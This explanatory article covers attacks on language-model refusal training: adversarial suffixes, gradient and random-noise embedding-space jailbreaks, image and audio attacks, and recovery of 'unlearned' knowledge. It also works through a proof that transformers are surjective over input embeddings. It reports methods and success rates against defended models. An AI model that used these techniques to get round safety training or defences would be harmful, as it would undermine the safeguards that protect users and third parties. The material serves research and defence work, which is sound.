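# Prompt Attacks on Language Models, and Why Embedding-Space Theory Does Not Cover Them

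## How a prompt becomes text, and where an attacker can interfere

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their replies by running such a network repeatedly, adding a word or part of a word each time. Their developers train them to decline some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and researchers have written many papers on inputs that get around this training.

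Researchers attack language models in two ways. A prompt attack changes only the text that goes in. An embedding-space attack skips the text and directly sets the numbers the model would have converted it into. Anyone with a chat window can try a prompt attack, while an embedding-space attack normally requires a copy of the model. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that someone who can set those numbers freely can produce almost any internal output vector in a common type of model, but it also states that the theorem does not directly apply to prompts. The reason lies in how a model turns a question into a reply.

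### From a question to a reply

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) follows the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" through a chat model. Before the model runs, the chat service puts a system prompt in front of the question, with markers that separate the two. The system prompt contains standing instructions from whoever operates the service. A program then cuts the whole string into tokens, which are pieces of text from the fixed list, or vocabulary, that the model can read and write. In English most tokens are whole words, but other languages are split more finely. The textbook counts 27 tokens in a German sentence of 12 words. Each token has a number. With a system prompt of two short sentences, the input for the Darwin question comes to 29 numbers, and only the last eight represent what the user typed.

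The network computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers, so each token is first converted to a vector called its embedding. The textbook's chapter *Transformers* describes this step as a table lookup. The model stores a matrix $E$ with $d$ columns and one row for each token in the vocabulary, and token 17,360 gets row 17,360. The width $d$ is 768 or 1,024 in the Darwin example and, according to NVIDIA's documentation for its model-serving software, 4,096 in Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B. Training sets the entries of $E$, and after that the same token gets the same row in every prompt. Some models add another vector for the token's position, and others bring position in at a later stage. In both cases, the writer of a prompt controls only the choice and order of tokens.

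The embeddings then pass through a stack of transformer layers, from 12 in some small models to 96 or more in large ones. Each layer's input and output vectors have the same number of entries, $d$, so the layers can be stacked. Within a layer, an attention step first brings information from earlier positions into the vector at each position. A mask hides later positions because the model's task is to predict what follows. A feed-forward step then processes each position separately. Two details matter later for the theorem: the model rescales the vector to a standard size before each step, and it adds the step's result to the vector that came in.

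Only the vector at the last position decides the next token. Call it $h$. The model compares $h$ with one stored vector per token (most models reuse the rows of $E$ here) and gets a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores $u$ into probabilities $y$ that add up to one:

$$u = hE^{\top}, \qquad y_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

In an earlier draft of the same book, Jurafsky and Martin give an example of this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The scores 1.2 for *all*, 0.9 for *the*, 0.1 for *your* and −0.5 for *that* become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

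The program running the model now picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here *all*, so the same model and prompt always give the same reply. The text tends to be generic and repetitive, so chat services usually sample instead, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. In this example, they would draw *the* one time in three. A temperature setting adjusts how random the draw is by dividing every score by the temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of *all* rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

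Suppose the model produces *Charles* as the first word of its answer about Darwin. The program looks up the embedding of *Charles*, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again to get the next token. This process, called autoregressive generation, continues until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the reply. The prompt's author chose only the rows at the start of the sequence. The later rows depend on the model's output, but they also come from the embedding table.

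### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A network trained only on web text will continue almost any text it is given. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, some of which are refusals. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a request for someone else's social security number, paired with a reply that declines and says why. In a later stage, the training data contain two replies to the same request, one marked as better, and an algorithm adjusts the weights (the network's trained numbers) to make the better reply more probable and the worse one less probable. Refusal training is the part of this process that teaches a model to decline.

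These attacks all work by shifting probabilities. They remove no tokens from the vocabulary, and the softmax gives every possible reply some probability after every prompt, because an exponential is never zero. With plain sampling, a model can therefore produce any text after any prompt, though usually with odds too small to matter. Asking whether a model can produce a given text is more informative under greedy decoding, where a prompt either yields the text or does not.

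A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its training would otherwise have led it to refuse. Many are handwritten. Jiang and Haghtalab's literature review lists role-play in a fictional world, requests in cipher, and requests in languages for which developers had little refusal data. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that automatically searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens that goes after an unchanged request and makes a compliant reply more likely.

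*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses the related but distinct term "prompt injection" for attacks that get a model or application to treat the attacker's content as instructions. The attacker need not be the user, because the content may sit in a web page, an email or a code repository that the application later pastes into the prompt. The model receives this content as tokens, like any other text, so what holds for prompts in general also holds for it.

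### Where an attacker can act

The route from question to reply offers several places to interfere, and they differ in who can get at them.

| Place | What the attacker sets | Who can usually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Part of the prompt | Any user of a hosted service; authors of documents that the service feeds to the model |
| Images | Pixel values, which an encoder converts into vectors | Anyone who can send images to a model that accepts them |
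| Embeddings | The input vectors themselves | Holders of the weights; clients of a server that accepts embeddings |
| Internal states | Vectors between the layers | Holders of the weights |
| Weights | The trained numbers of the network | Holders of the weights; to a degree, customers of a fine-tuning service |

The user of a hosted service is the most restricted attacker. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) makes the usual assumptions about this attacker, who can send any text, read the replies and try again, but cannot see the weights or the system prompt. The researchers tested seven models under these assumptions, even though anyone can download the models' weights. The restriction to text can therefore be the testers' choice as well as a result of how a model is made available.

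An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights is not limited to sending it text. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, point out that most research had focused on token-level attacks because services like ChatGPT accept only natural language, but that someone running an open model can set the embeddings directly. The attacker can also add a chosen vector to the model's internal states while it runs (activation steering), or retrain the model until it stops refusing.

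Some services let users do more than send text prompts. For example, vLLM, a popular open-source server, has a *prompt embeds* feature that lets a client mix ready-made embeddings with text in the same message. Its documentation tells operators to enable the feature only for trusted users, because embeddings of the wrong shape may crash the server. Fine-tuning services let customers change a model's weights by supplying training examples, without ever seeing the weights.

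Image inputs give an attacker more freedom than text does, but less than direct control of the embeddings would. In a typical model that accepts images, an encoder network converts each image into vectors that join the sequence alongside the token embeddings. These vectors need not match any row of the embedding table, so an image can produce input vectors that no text can. But the attacker is limited to vectors that the encoder can compute from some image. Jiang and Haghtalab note that many models share a few publicly available encoders, such as CLIP, which helps attackers who cannot see the rest of the model.

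*SoK* (2025), a survey of prompt security, defines three terms for what an attacker can see. Black-box access means seeing only inputs and outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the architecture and the gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. Gray-box access lies in between, for example when a service also reports token probabilities.

What an attacker can see is separate from what the attacker can change. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise lists knowledge and capabilities separately in its taxonomy of attacks. Zou and colleagues needed white-box access to open models to find their suffixes, but then pasted them into ChatGPT and other services as ordinary text. That is still a prompt attack, because only text went into the model under attack.

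### Universal, transferable, successful

An attack string is universal if it works on many different requests. Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tested it on 100 others. Schwinn and colleagues define a universal embedding-space attack in the same way, as one set of vectors that keeps the average error low across many requests.

An attack is transferable if it was found on one model and also works on another. Text has a clear advantage over embeddings here because every chat model accepts text, while embeddings are specific to one model. According to NVIDIA's documentation, embeddings must come from exactly the model the server is running. Two models may differ in both the width of their vectors and the rows of their embedding tables.

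The attack success rate is the share of test requests on which an attack gets the response it aims for, and it depends heavily on who or what judges the responses. In one test, Zou and colleagues counted a success only when the model produced an exact target string. In another, they accepted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request, and sometimes a human had to decide whether a response qualified. A method that takes less work is to search each response for stock refusal phrases. Schwinn and colleagues warn that this method can count nonsense as a success and a harmful response that contains an apology as a failure.

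The number of attempts matters as much. Against GPT-3.5, one of Zou and colleagues' suffixes succeeded on 47.4% of requests. When they tried several suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate was 86.6%. A comparison between attacks therefore needs the same judge and the same number of tries for each.

### Two input spaces

How far apart are prompts and embeddings as spaces to search? Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a suffix of 20 tokens, the length that Zou and colleagues used. The number of possible suffixes is

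$$50{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{94}.$$

No computer could try them all, but the number is finite. Now let the attacker set 20 embeddings of 4,096 numbers each. That makes 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 numbers, each free to take any value, so the attacker moves in a continuous space of 81,920 dimensions. (Real computers round, so strictly this space is finite too. At 16 bits per number it has about $10^{394{,}000}$ points.)

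Even if each of the 4,096 coordinates at a single position could take only two values, there would be about $10^{1{,}233}$ possible vectors and only 50,000 table rows, so almost every vector an attacker could choose corresponds to no token. An attacker who controls embeddings can search by repeatedly taking small steps in whatever direction makes the wanted reply more likely, but one limited to tokens has to jump from one row to another, and a row in roughly the right direction may not help.

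Every prompt is also a sequence of embeddings, so embeddings can make a model do anything a prompt can, but the reverse does not follow. This hardly matters to someone with open weights, who can use embeddings directly. Hundreds of millions of people, however, can reach a model only through text. Almost any output vector comes from some choice of embeddings. Whether Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem applies to what these people can get from a model depends on whether those vectors also come from prompts.

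## Attacks that change the embeddings directly

An attacker who can set a model's input vectors gets past refusal training by searching for vectors that make the reply begin with a few chosen words of agreement. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) described this attack on open chat models, and *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2024) tested it at length.

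### Searching for vectors

The weights stay frozen throughout. Call the embeddings of the request $x$, the extra vectors that the attacker appends $z$, and the chosen opening $y$, made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$. The opening can be as bland as "Sure, the answer is". The attacker measures how improbable it is under the model:

$$L(z) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log p(y_j \mid x, z, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

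The probability of the whole opening is $\exp(-L)$, so when $L$ is close to zero the model will almost certainly start its reply that way. The attacker needs only the opening because each token of a reply depends on the tokens before it, and a model that has begun by agreeing usually continues to comply.

To lower $L$, the attacker computes its gradient, which contains one slope for each number in $z$. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights. Every number in $z$ then moves by a fixed amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction reduces $L$:

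$$z \leftarrow z - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla L(z))$$

A small step of this kind lowers $L$ by roughly $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute slopes over every number in $z$. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers give 81,920 slopes. If their absolute values average 0.001 and $\alpha$ is 0.01, one step lowers $L$ by about 0.82, which more than doubles the probability of the opening. Every such step produces another valid input, whereas an attacker limited to tokens can use the gradient only to choose replacement tokens to test.

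In the 2023 paper, the search took an average of 8.8 passes forward and back through Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat model to produce the chosen opening, and it succeeded for every request in a test set from Zou and colleagues. Using the raw gradient instead of its sign took about ten times as many steps. Producing the opening did not guarantee an answer, and some replies drifted into repeating one phrase.

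### With and without a limit

Schwinn and colleagues put no limit on how far the vectors could move, because they wanted to find a model's worst-case behaviour. An unbounded attack is the right test for a model with public weights, since a real attacker would face no limit either.

The bounded version keeps each input vector $v_i$ within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the embedding of a real token $t_i$:

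$$\lVert v_i - E_{t_i} \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

Attacks that change the embeddings directly are mainly used in adversarial training, in which a model learns to refuse harmful requests even when someone has shifted its input vectors. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) analyses this training mathematically for a simplified transformer.

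In image recognition, a small $\varepsilon$ means that the altered picture still looks the same to a person, but it has no such meaning for text. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than the distance from a token's embedding to the nearest other token's embedding, the only point in the permitted region that a prompt can reach is the token's own embedding.

### Success rates and cost

For the 2024 paper, Schwinn and colleagues ran the unbounded attack on harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection and had a judge model score the replies. They checked the output at 20 points during each search and counted a success if any of those replies was harmful. They compared the results with three automated prompt attacks (AutoDAN, PAIR, and Zou and colleagues' GCG) and with a fourth that uses a template handwritten for each model.

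| Model | Best of the three automated prompt attacks | Prompt attack with handwritten template | Embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 89.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 93.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 34.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B with circuit breaking | 23.3% | no template available | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breaking | 0% | no template available | 100% |

Circuit breaking is a defence that trains a model to disrupt its own internal states when it starts to produce harmful text. On the three models without it, the best prompt attack did as well as the embedding attack, but the prompt attacks took 213 to 2,216 seconds on average, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 seconds for the embedding attack. Only the embedding attack worked reliably on the two defended models. It also reached a 100% success rate on the much larger Llama 3 70B.

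Schwinn and colleagues then optimised a universal set of vectors on half of the requests and tested it on the other half. It succeeded on 91.6% of the test requests with Llama 2 and on more than 96% with each of the circuit-breaking models. For comparison, they fine-tuned Llama 2 to stop refusing, which gave a success rate of 88.8% after 50 steps. The universal vectors reached that rate after 9 steps, used less memory and required no examples of harmful text.

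The replies stayed fluent, judging by their perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model), which was lower under attack than without it. This is limited evidence of fluency, because repetitive text also has low perplexity. Schwinn and colleagues also did not check whether the replies were correct.

A more recent attack works without a search. In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the embeddings of an unaltered request, generate a reply, and draw new noise if the model refuses. They tested this on six open models of up to 9 billion parameters, using the 100 requests in another collection, JailbreakBench. Every request eventually succeeded on every model, typically within 20 draws and a minute of computing on one GPU.

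Two of the six models complied with nearly every request even without noise, so their results show little about its effect. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Phi-4-mini are more informative because these models complied with only 8%, 13% and 16% of the plain requests. Dubey and colleagues also reran Schwinn and colleagues' attack, which had an average success rate of 81% across the six models but only 58% on Llama 3.1. The comparison slightly favours the noise, which got extra attempts on difficult requests while the other methods got 20 attempts per request. However, Dubey and colleagues report that more attempts did not help the other methods. The comparison also uses a different judge and different requests from the 2024 experiments, so the 81% does not contradict the earlier 100%.

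### Recovering deleted knowledge

Unlearning is training that aims to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. One well-known test case is a version of Llama 2 trained to forget Harry Potter. Schwinn and colleagues wrote 55 questions about the books. The original Llama 2 answered 19 correctly, and the unlearned model answered 2. They searched for vectors that would make the model begin its response with words that gave no hint of the answer. With a single universal vector, the unlearned model answered 17 questions correctly.

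That figure counts a question as answered if any of 20 attempts produced the right answer, and it includes text decoded from the model's middle layers. The original model's 19 came from one attempt per question. Ordinary sampling, with 100 replies per question and no attack, recovered 27.8% of the answers, compared with 30.9% for the vector, so someone could have recovered much of the "deleted" knowledge by prompting the model repeatedly.

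The second unlearning test used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. Researchers teach a model these facts and then try to remove them. Embedding attacks raised the word overlap between the unlearned models' answers and the correct ones from under 0.3 to about 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Schwinn and colleagues also applied the method to pretraining data. They optimised vectors on 527 pairs of sentences from the first Harry Potter book, then gave Llama 3 8B the first sentence of each of 100 other pairs. The vectors raised the overlap between the model's continuation and the book's next sentence from 0.11 to 0.22.

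In all such tests, it is hard to tell whether the vectors draw knowledge out of a model or put it in. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) optimised vectors towards the complete answer instead of a neutral opening. Llama 2 models that had unlearned TOFU needed between 3.06 and 3.40 vectors on average to produce the answers. A Llama 2 model that had never seen TOFU's invented authors needed 3.07, and since it could not have known the answers, the vectors must have supplied them. The team also optimised vectors towards random strings, and a single vector was enough to make a model write 150 random characters.

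*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines an attack that put 100 optimised tokens before each of about 1,300 multiple-choice questions, after which the model answered nearly 55% correctly. Storing that many answers takes about 1,430 bits, and 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500, so even a prompt attack might have supplied the answers itself. A single embedding vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, can hold 65,536 bits.

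This objection is weaker against Schwinn and colleagues' Harry Potter result. Their target opening left out the answers, and a universal attack optimised on a quarter of the questions still recovered 28.6% on the rest. The gradients came from the unlearned model itself, so any information the vectors carried about the unseen questions must have come from that model too. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) also optimised every attack to work on any question when they tested 65 models that had unlearned hazardous biology, so that a success would reflect knowledge in the model and not an answer forced on it.

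Developers can also keep the knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and then attacked the resulting models' vectors at five depths, beginning with the embeddings. The filtered models resisted these attacks about as well as models with circuit breaking, but none of the defences withstood a combination of attacks.

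### Why the vectors work on only one model

Schwinn and colleagues found that replacing each of these vectors with the nearest row of the embedding table and typing the corresponding tokens into a chat window does not produce a working attack.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, ran into the same problem when they optimised one vector to stop reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, from ever finishing. With the vector in front of 50 maths problems, a model ran to its 4,000-token limit every time, compared with 2% of the time without it. When they rounded the vector to the nearest token, the loss returned to its level before optimisation, because the rounding error was larger than the attack could tolerate. To trigger the effect from text, they had to write the vector into the model's own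 embedding table as the row for a trigger phrase, which works only if the victim installs the altered model.

Embedding attacks can indirectly produce text prompts. Schwinn and colleagues applied universal vectors to Llama 2 and asked it to write jailbreak prompts for requests not used in the optimisation. With 200 tries per request, 43.6% of the requests yielded a prompt that worked. Without the vectors, the model generally refused to write any.

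Moving the attack vectors themselves to another model fails because the two models use different coordinates, even if their vectors have the same width. Suppose someone multiplies every row of a model's embedding table $E$ by a rotation matrix $Q$ and adds a step that undoes the rotation before the first layer. The new model gives the same replies to every prompt, but an attack vector $z$ from the old model no longer works, because its equivalent in the new model is $zQ$. Separately trained models differ by far more than a rotation, and nothing in training aligns their coordinates.

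### Continuous inputs in deployed systems

Audio, like images, usually passes through an encoder before reaching the language model, and an attack on it can take the same form as the search above. *Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) maximises the probability of a chosen opening by changing the recording by a small amount $\delta$ while keeping the text prompt fixed. The gradient runs back through the encoder to the sound wave, so the attacker needs the model's weights. The attacker's freedom depends on the model's design. *GRM* (2026) explains that some models project audio features straight into the text embedding space, while others first convert speech into tokens from a fixed list. In the second design, the attacker's continuous recording still reaches the language model as a sequence of discrete tokens.

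The simplest attacks can also be effective in audio. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks on ten open models and found that wrapping a request in a story was effective and fast. This attack changes the meaning of the words and does not use the continuous input.

Image attacks have transferred to closed models, at least for a simpler goal than jailbreaking. Researchers alter a picture so that a model describes it as if it were a different one, without access to that model's weights. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Success rates depend on how closely the model's description has to match the target. *Frequency-Domain Regularized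 Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports rates of 3.3% to 15% for a related attack on slightly older models, using a strict similarity threshold of 0.9.

Retrieval is a newer channel. Many applications search a document collection and paste the results into the prompt. To save space, some systems store the documents as vectors instead. In *Compression Beyond the Uncompressed* (2026), a compressor network turns each document into a short sequence of vectors ahead of time, and the language model takes these as input in place of the text. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses one stored set of vectors both to find a document and to feed it to the model.

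vLLM's *prompt embeds* feature can pass such vectors to a model. AWS's *Prompt embeddings on Neuron* suggests the feature for vectors from a retrieval pipeline or an image encoder, and NVIDIA promotes it as a way to keep prompt text off the server.

How much an attacker gains depends on whether they control the text or the vectors. The author of a web page controls only the text that goes into the compressor, so they can produce only vectors that the compressor computes from some document. Someone who can alter the stored vectors or send vectors directly to the server can carry out an unrestricted embedding-space attack.

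## The proof that every output vector has an input

In Schwinn and colleagues' tests, the embedding attack succeeded on every harmful request, even against models with circuit breaking. That result could be specific to the models they chose. Jiang and Haghtalab ask more generally whether, for any output, a trained network has an input that produces it.

### Any output, for almost any weights

A function is surjective if it can produce every value in its output space. Doubling is surjective on the real numbers, but squaring is not, because it never produces a negative number. For a language model, the input is a sequence of vectors, one per position, and the output is the sequence of vectors that leaves the last layer. The theorem is about these vectors, and tokens are involved only when the model scores its vocabulary.

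Some settings of the weights limit what a network can produce. An attention step multiplies what it gathers from other positions by a matrix $V$, and if every entry of $V$ were zero, the step would always output zero. A nonzero matrix with no inverse is less restrictive, but it still confines its outputs to a lower-dimensional slice of the space. Trained matrices are almost never exactly non-invertible. A 2 × 2 matrix with rows $(a, b)$ and $(c, d)$ has no inverse only when $ad = bc$, and four numbers drawn at random satisfy that equation with probability zero. The set of matrices with no inverse therefore has measure zero, meaning that it takes up no volume, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper.

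Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call a type of network almost always surjective if, outside a measure-zero set of weights, it can produce every output except possibly a measure-zero set of outputs. They argue that training depends on so many partly random choices, such as the order of the data, that the final weights are in effect a draw from a high-dimensional distribution. One objection is that training tends to push matrices towards lower rank, where the exceptions lie. They reply that training makes some directions very weak but not exactly zero, so certain outputs may require very large or unusual inputs. Deliberately compressing a matrix to a lower rank, however, does put the weights in the excluded set.

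For the most common kind of transformer, the theorem holds for every setting of the weights, including $V = 0$, because of the way each step combines its result with its input.

### The proof for one step

Write $f$ for the computation in either step of a transformer layer, attention or feed-forward, and start with a single vector $x$ of $d$ numbers. The model normalises $x$, applies $f$, and adds the result to the original $x$:

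$$g(x) = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$$

Adding the input back in is known as a residual connection, and normalising before $f$ is pre-normalisation. The usual form of layer normalisation is

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta,$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny positive number that prevents division by zero.

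The fraction has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$, however long $x$ is. All possible values of $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ therefore lie in a ball of radius $\sqrt{d}\,\lVert\gamma\rVert + \lVert\beta\rVert$. Attention and feed-forward networks are continuous, and a continuous function on a closed ball of finite radius has a largest value. So there is some finite number $M$ with

$$\lVert f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) \rVert \le M \quad \text{for every } x.$$

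Now choose any target $y$. An input that produces it must satisfy $x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) = y$, which rearranges to

$$x = F(x), \qquad F(x) = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

The problem is now to find a fixed point of $F$, a vector $x$ with $F(x) = x$. By the triangle inequality, $\lVert F(x)\rVert \le R$ for every $x$, where $R = \lVert y\rVert + M$. So $F$ maps the ball of radius $R$ into itself.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that every continuous function from a closed ball into itself has at least one fixed point. $F$ is such a function, so there is a vector $x^*$ with $x^* = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x^*))$, and hence $g(x^*) = y$. Since $y$ was arbitrary, $g$ is surjective. The input $x^*$ is also at most a distance $M$ from the target $y$.

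Scientific American's *Holly Krieger's Favorite Theorem* illustrates Brouwer's theorem with a mug of tea, in which at least one molecule ends up where it started however you stir it. The theorem requires continuity, and Theorem of the Day shows why with a map of the Netherlands. Cutting the map in half and swapping the halves leaves no location in its original place.

The same requirement explains why $\varepsilon$ matters. Take a single number $x$, normalise it to $x/\sqrt{x^2+\varepsilon}$, and let $f$ multiply by 3. If $\varepsilon$ were zero, the normalised value would be 1 for every positive $x$ and −1 for every negative $x$, so $g$ would jump from −3 to 3 and never equal 1. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, $g$ rises steeply but continuously between those values, and an input of about 0.0011 gives an output of 1.

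The only properties of normalisation that the proof uses are continuity and boundedness. Jiang and Haghtalab note that the proof therefore also works for RMSNorm, a variant common in recent models that does not subtract the mean.

### A worked example with three solutions

Let $2\sin x$ stand in for $f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, since it is continuous and never exceeds 2 in size, and ask for an output of 10:

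$$x + 2\sin x = 10$$

Here $F(x) = 10 - 2\sin x$, which always lies between 8 and 12. In one dimension, Brouwer's theorem means that a continuous curve cannot get from one side of a line to the other without crossing it. The left-hand side, $x + 2\sin x$, is 9.98 at $x = 8$ and 10.93 at $x = 12$, so it equals 10 somewhere in between.

It does so three times, at about 8.03, 8.75 and 11.62. The theorem guarantees at least one input and does not rule out others.

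In the example, the left-hand side is rising at 8.03, falling at 8.75 and rising again at 11.62, so the number of rising solutions minus the number of falling ones is 1. Jiang and Haghtalab give a second proof of their theorem using this kind of signed count, called the Brouwer degree. They replace $f$ by $t f$ and gradually lower $t$ from 1 to 0. The bound $M$ keeps every solution within a fixed distance of the target throughout. Solutions can meet and cancel only in pairs of opposite sign, so the signed count never changes. At $t = 0$ the equation is $x = y$, which has one solution and a count of 1. The count was therefore also 1 at the start, so the original equation has at least one solution.

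Neither proof gives a way to find the input. An obvious method, applying $F$ repeatedly from some starting point, does not always converge to a fixed point. Starting from 8, it converges to 8.03. Starting from 10, it goes to 11.09 and then 11.99, and alternates between those two values forever, even though a solution lies between them.

### From one vector to a whole model

A language model processes many positions at once, and attention mixes information between them, but the proof hardly changes. The $n$ input vectors, joined end to end, form one vector of $nd$ numbers, and $f$ can be any continuous function of all the normalised vectors together. Normalisation keeps each vector in a bounded region, so the whole list of normalised vectors is bounded, $f$ is bounded on it, and Brouwer's theorem applies in $nd$ dimensions.

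The result extends to stacked layers because one surjective function applied after another is surjective. An input that produces the target at the last step becomes the target for the step before, and so on down to the first layer. If two copies of the function in the example run in a row and the target is again 10, the second copy outputs 10 when given 11.62, and the first outputs 11.62 when given about 12.25. An input of about 12.25 therefore gives 10 after both steps, as do four other inputs.

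In this way, Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that a whole GPT-style transformer is surjective, meaning that for any sequence of output vectors, some sequence of input vectors of the same length produces it. They apply the same argument to diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and repeatedly adding a computed correction. Each update is again an input plus a function of the normalised input, so they conclude that every possible image has some starting noise that leads to it, provided the generator adds no further noise along the way.

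### Why the parts fail without the whole

Attention on its own, without normalisation or a residual connection, has no such guarantee. Consider two positions holding one number each, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and set the weights so that the attention position 2 pays to position $j$ is proportional to $e^{-a_j a_2}$. Let $a_1 = 1$, which makes the first output 1. The second output is a weighted average of $a_1$ and $a_2$:

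$$b_2 = (1-\lambda) + \lambda a_2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1 + e^{a_2^2 - a_2}}$$

As an attacker increases $a_2$ to get a large $b_2$, the weight $\lambda$ falls quickly. At $a_2 = 2$, $\lambda$ is 0.12 and $b_2$ is 1.12. At $a_2 = 3$, $\lambda$ is 0.002 and $b_2$ is back down to 1.005. For every $a_2$, $b_2$ stays between about 0.47 and 1.17, so no input produces the pair (1, 5).

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that, in any number of dimensions, softmax attention cannot produce some output vectors whenever the weights make a vector's attention to itself decrease as the vector gets longer. Such weights take up a positive volume of the parameter space, so softmax attention is not almost always surjective, though this does not show that every attention step misses some outputs.

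A feed-forward network may be unable to produce every output vector because its activation function has a floor. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so if all the weights feeding one output coordinate are positive, that coordinate can never drop below its fixed offset. GeLU, the smoother function in the GPT models, never goes below about −0.17, so the same argument works with a lower floor.

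This result is weaker than it may appear, because the proof needs only a set of weights with nonzero volume, however small. A typical feed-forward step in a small GPT-2 model has 3,072 weights feeding each output coordinate. If their signs were coin flips, the chance that all were positive would be 1 in $2^{3072}$. The theorem shows that these networks are not guaranteed to reach every output, but it provides little evidence about whether a typical trained one has unreachable outputs.

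The residual connection removes both obstacles. In the attention example, $b_2$ stays within a narrow range, so attention alone cannot produce every value. Adding the input back gives $a_2 + b_2$, and because $b_2$ is bounded, this sum takes every value as $a_2$ varies.

A residual connection alone does not guarantee that every output vector has an input. For example, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ is a small ReLU network, and adding the residual connection gives $x + |x|$, which is never negative. Normalising before the network fixes this, because $f$ then cannot grow quickly enough to cancel the input.

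The position of the normalisation also matters. The original 2017 transformer normalised after adding, computing $\mathrm{LN}(x + f(x))$, and normalisation cannot produce every vector. For one type of feed-forward network, Jiang and Haghtalab prove that this design still reaches every vector that the normalisation can produce, but they leave open whether this holds when layers are stacked.

Surjectivity does not always depend on normalisation. Linear attention drops the usual exponential and division, so its output grows with the cube of its input. For a single number $a$ the output is $k a^3$, which takes every value unless $k = 0$. Exceptions like this are why the result must exclude a measure-zero set. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that RetNet, a linear-attention design, is almost always surjective. Their proof builds the input one position at a time.

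Nearly all current language models use normalisation, but fine-tuning can remove it. *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes removing every normalisation step from GPT-2 models of all sizes this way, with only a small loss of accuracy at predicting text. The proof above would not cover such a model, though that does not make its outputs more limited in practice.

### From an output vector to a token

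Write $h$ for the last output vector and $e_i$ for the stored vector against which the model scores token $i$, so that the token's probability is proportional to $\exp(h \cdot e_i)$. Because an attacker with free control of the embeddings can produce any $h$, Jiang and Haghtalab suggest choosing $h = \lambda e_i$ for a large number $\lambda$. This works if the token's vector has a higher product with itself than with any other token's vector:

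$$e_i \cdot e_i > e_i \cdot e_j \quad \text{for all } j \ne i$$

Suppose the difference is at least 0.5 for each of 50,000 tokens. At $\lambda = 20$, token $i$'s score is at least 10 points higher than any other token's, and its probability is at least 0.30. At $\lambda = 40$, its score is at least 20 points higher, and its probability is above 0.9998.

Most real models do not allow this, because they normalise once more between the last layer and the scoring. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, explain that this final step places every vector on a sphere, so the scores lie on a high-dimensional ellipse. Doubling the length of $h$ therefore changes almost nothing. The constraint is strict enough to identify a model. When they compared the outputs of several open models, including two versions of OLMo 2 from the end of the same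 training run, each model's outputs lay closest to its own ellipse by several orders of magnitude.

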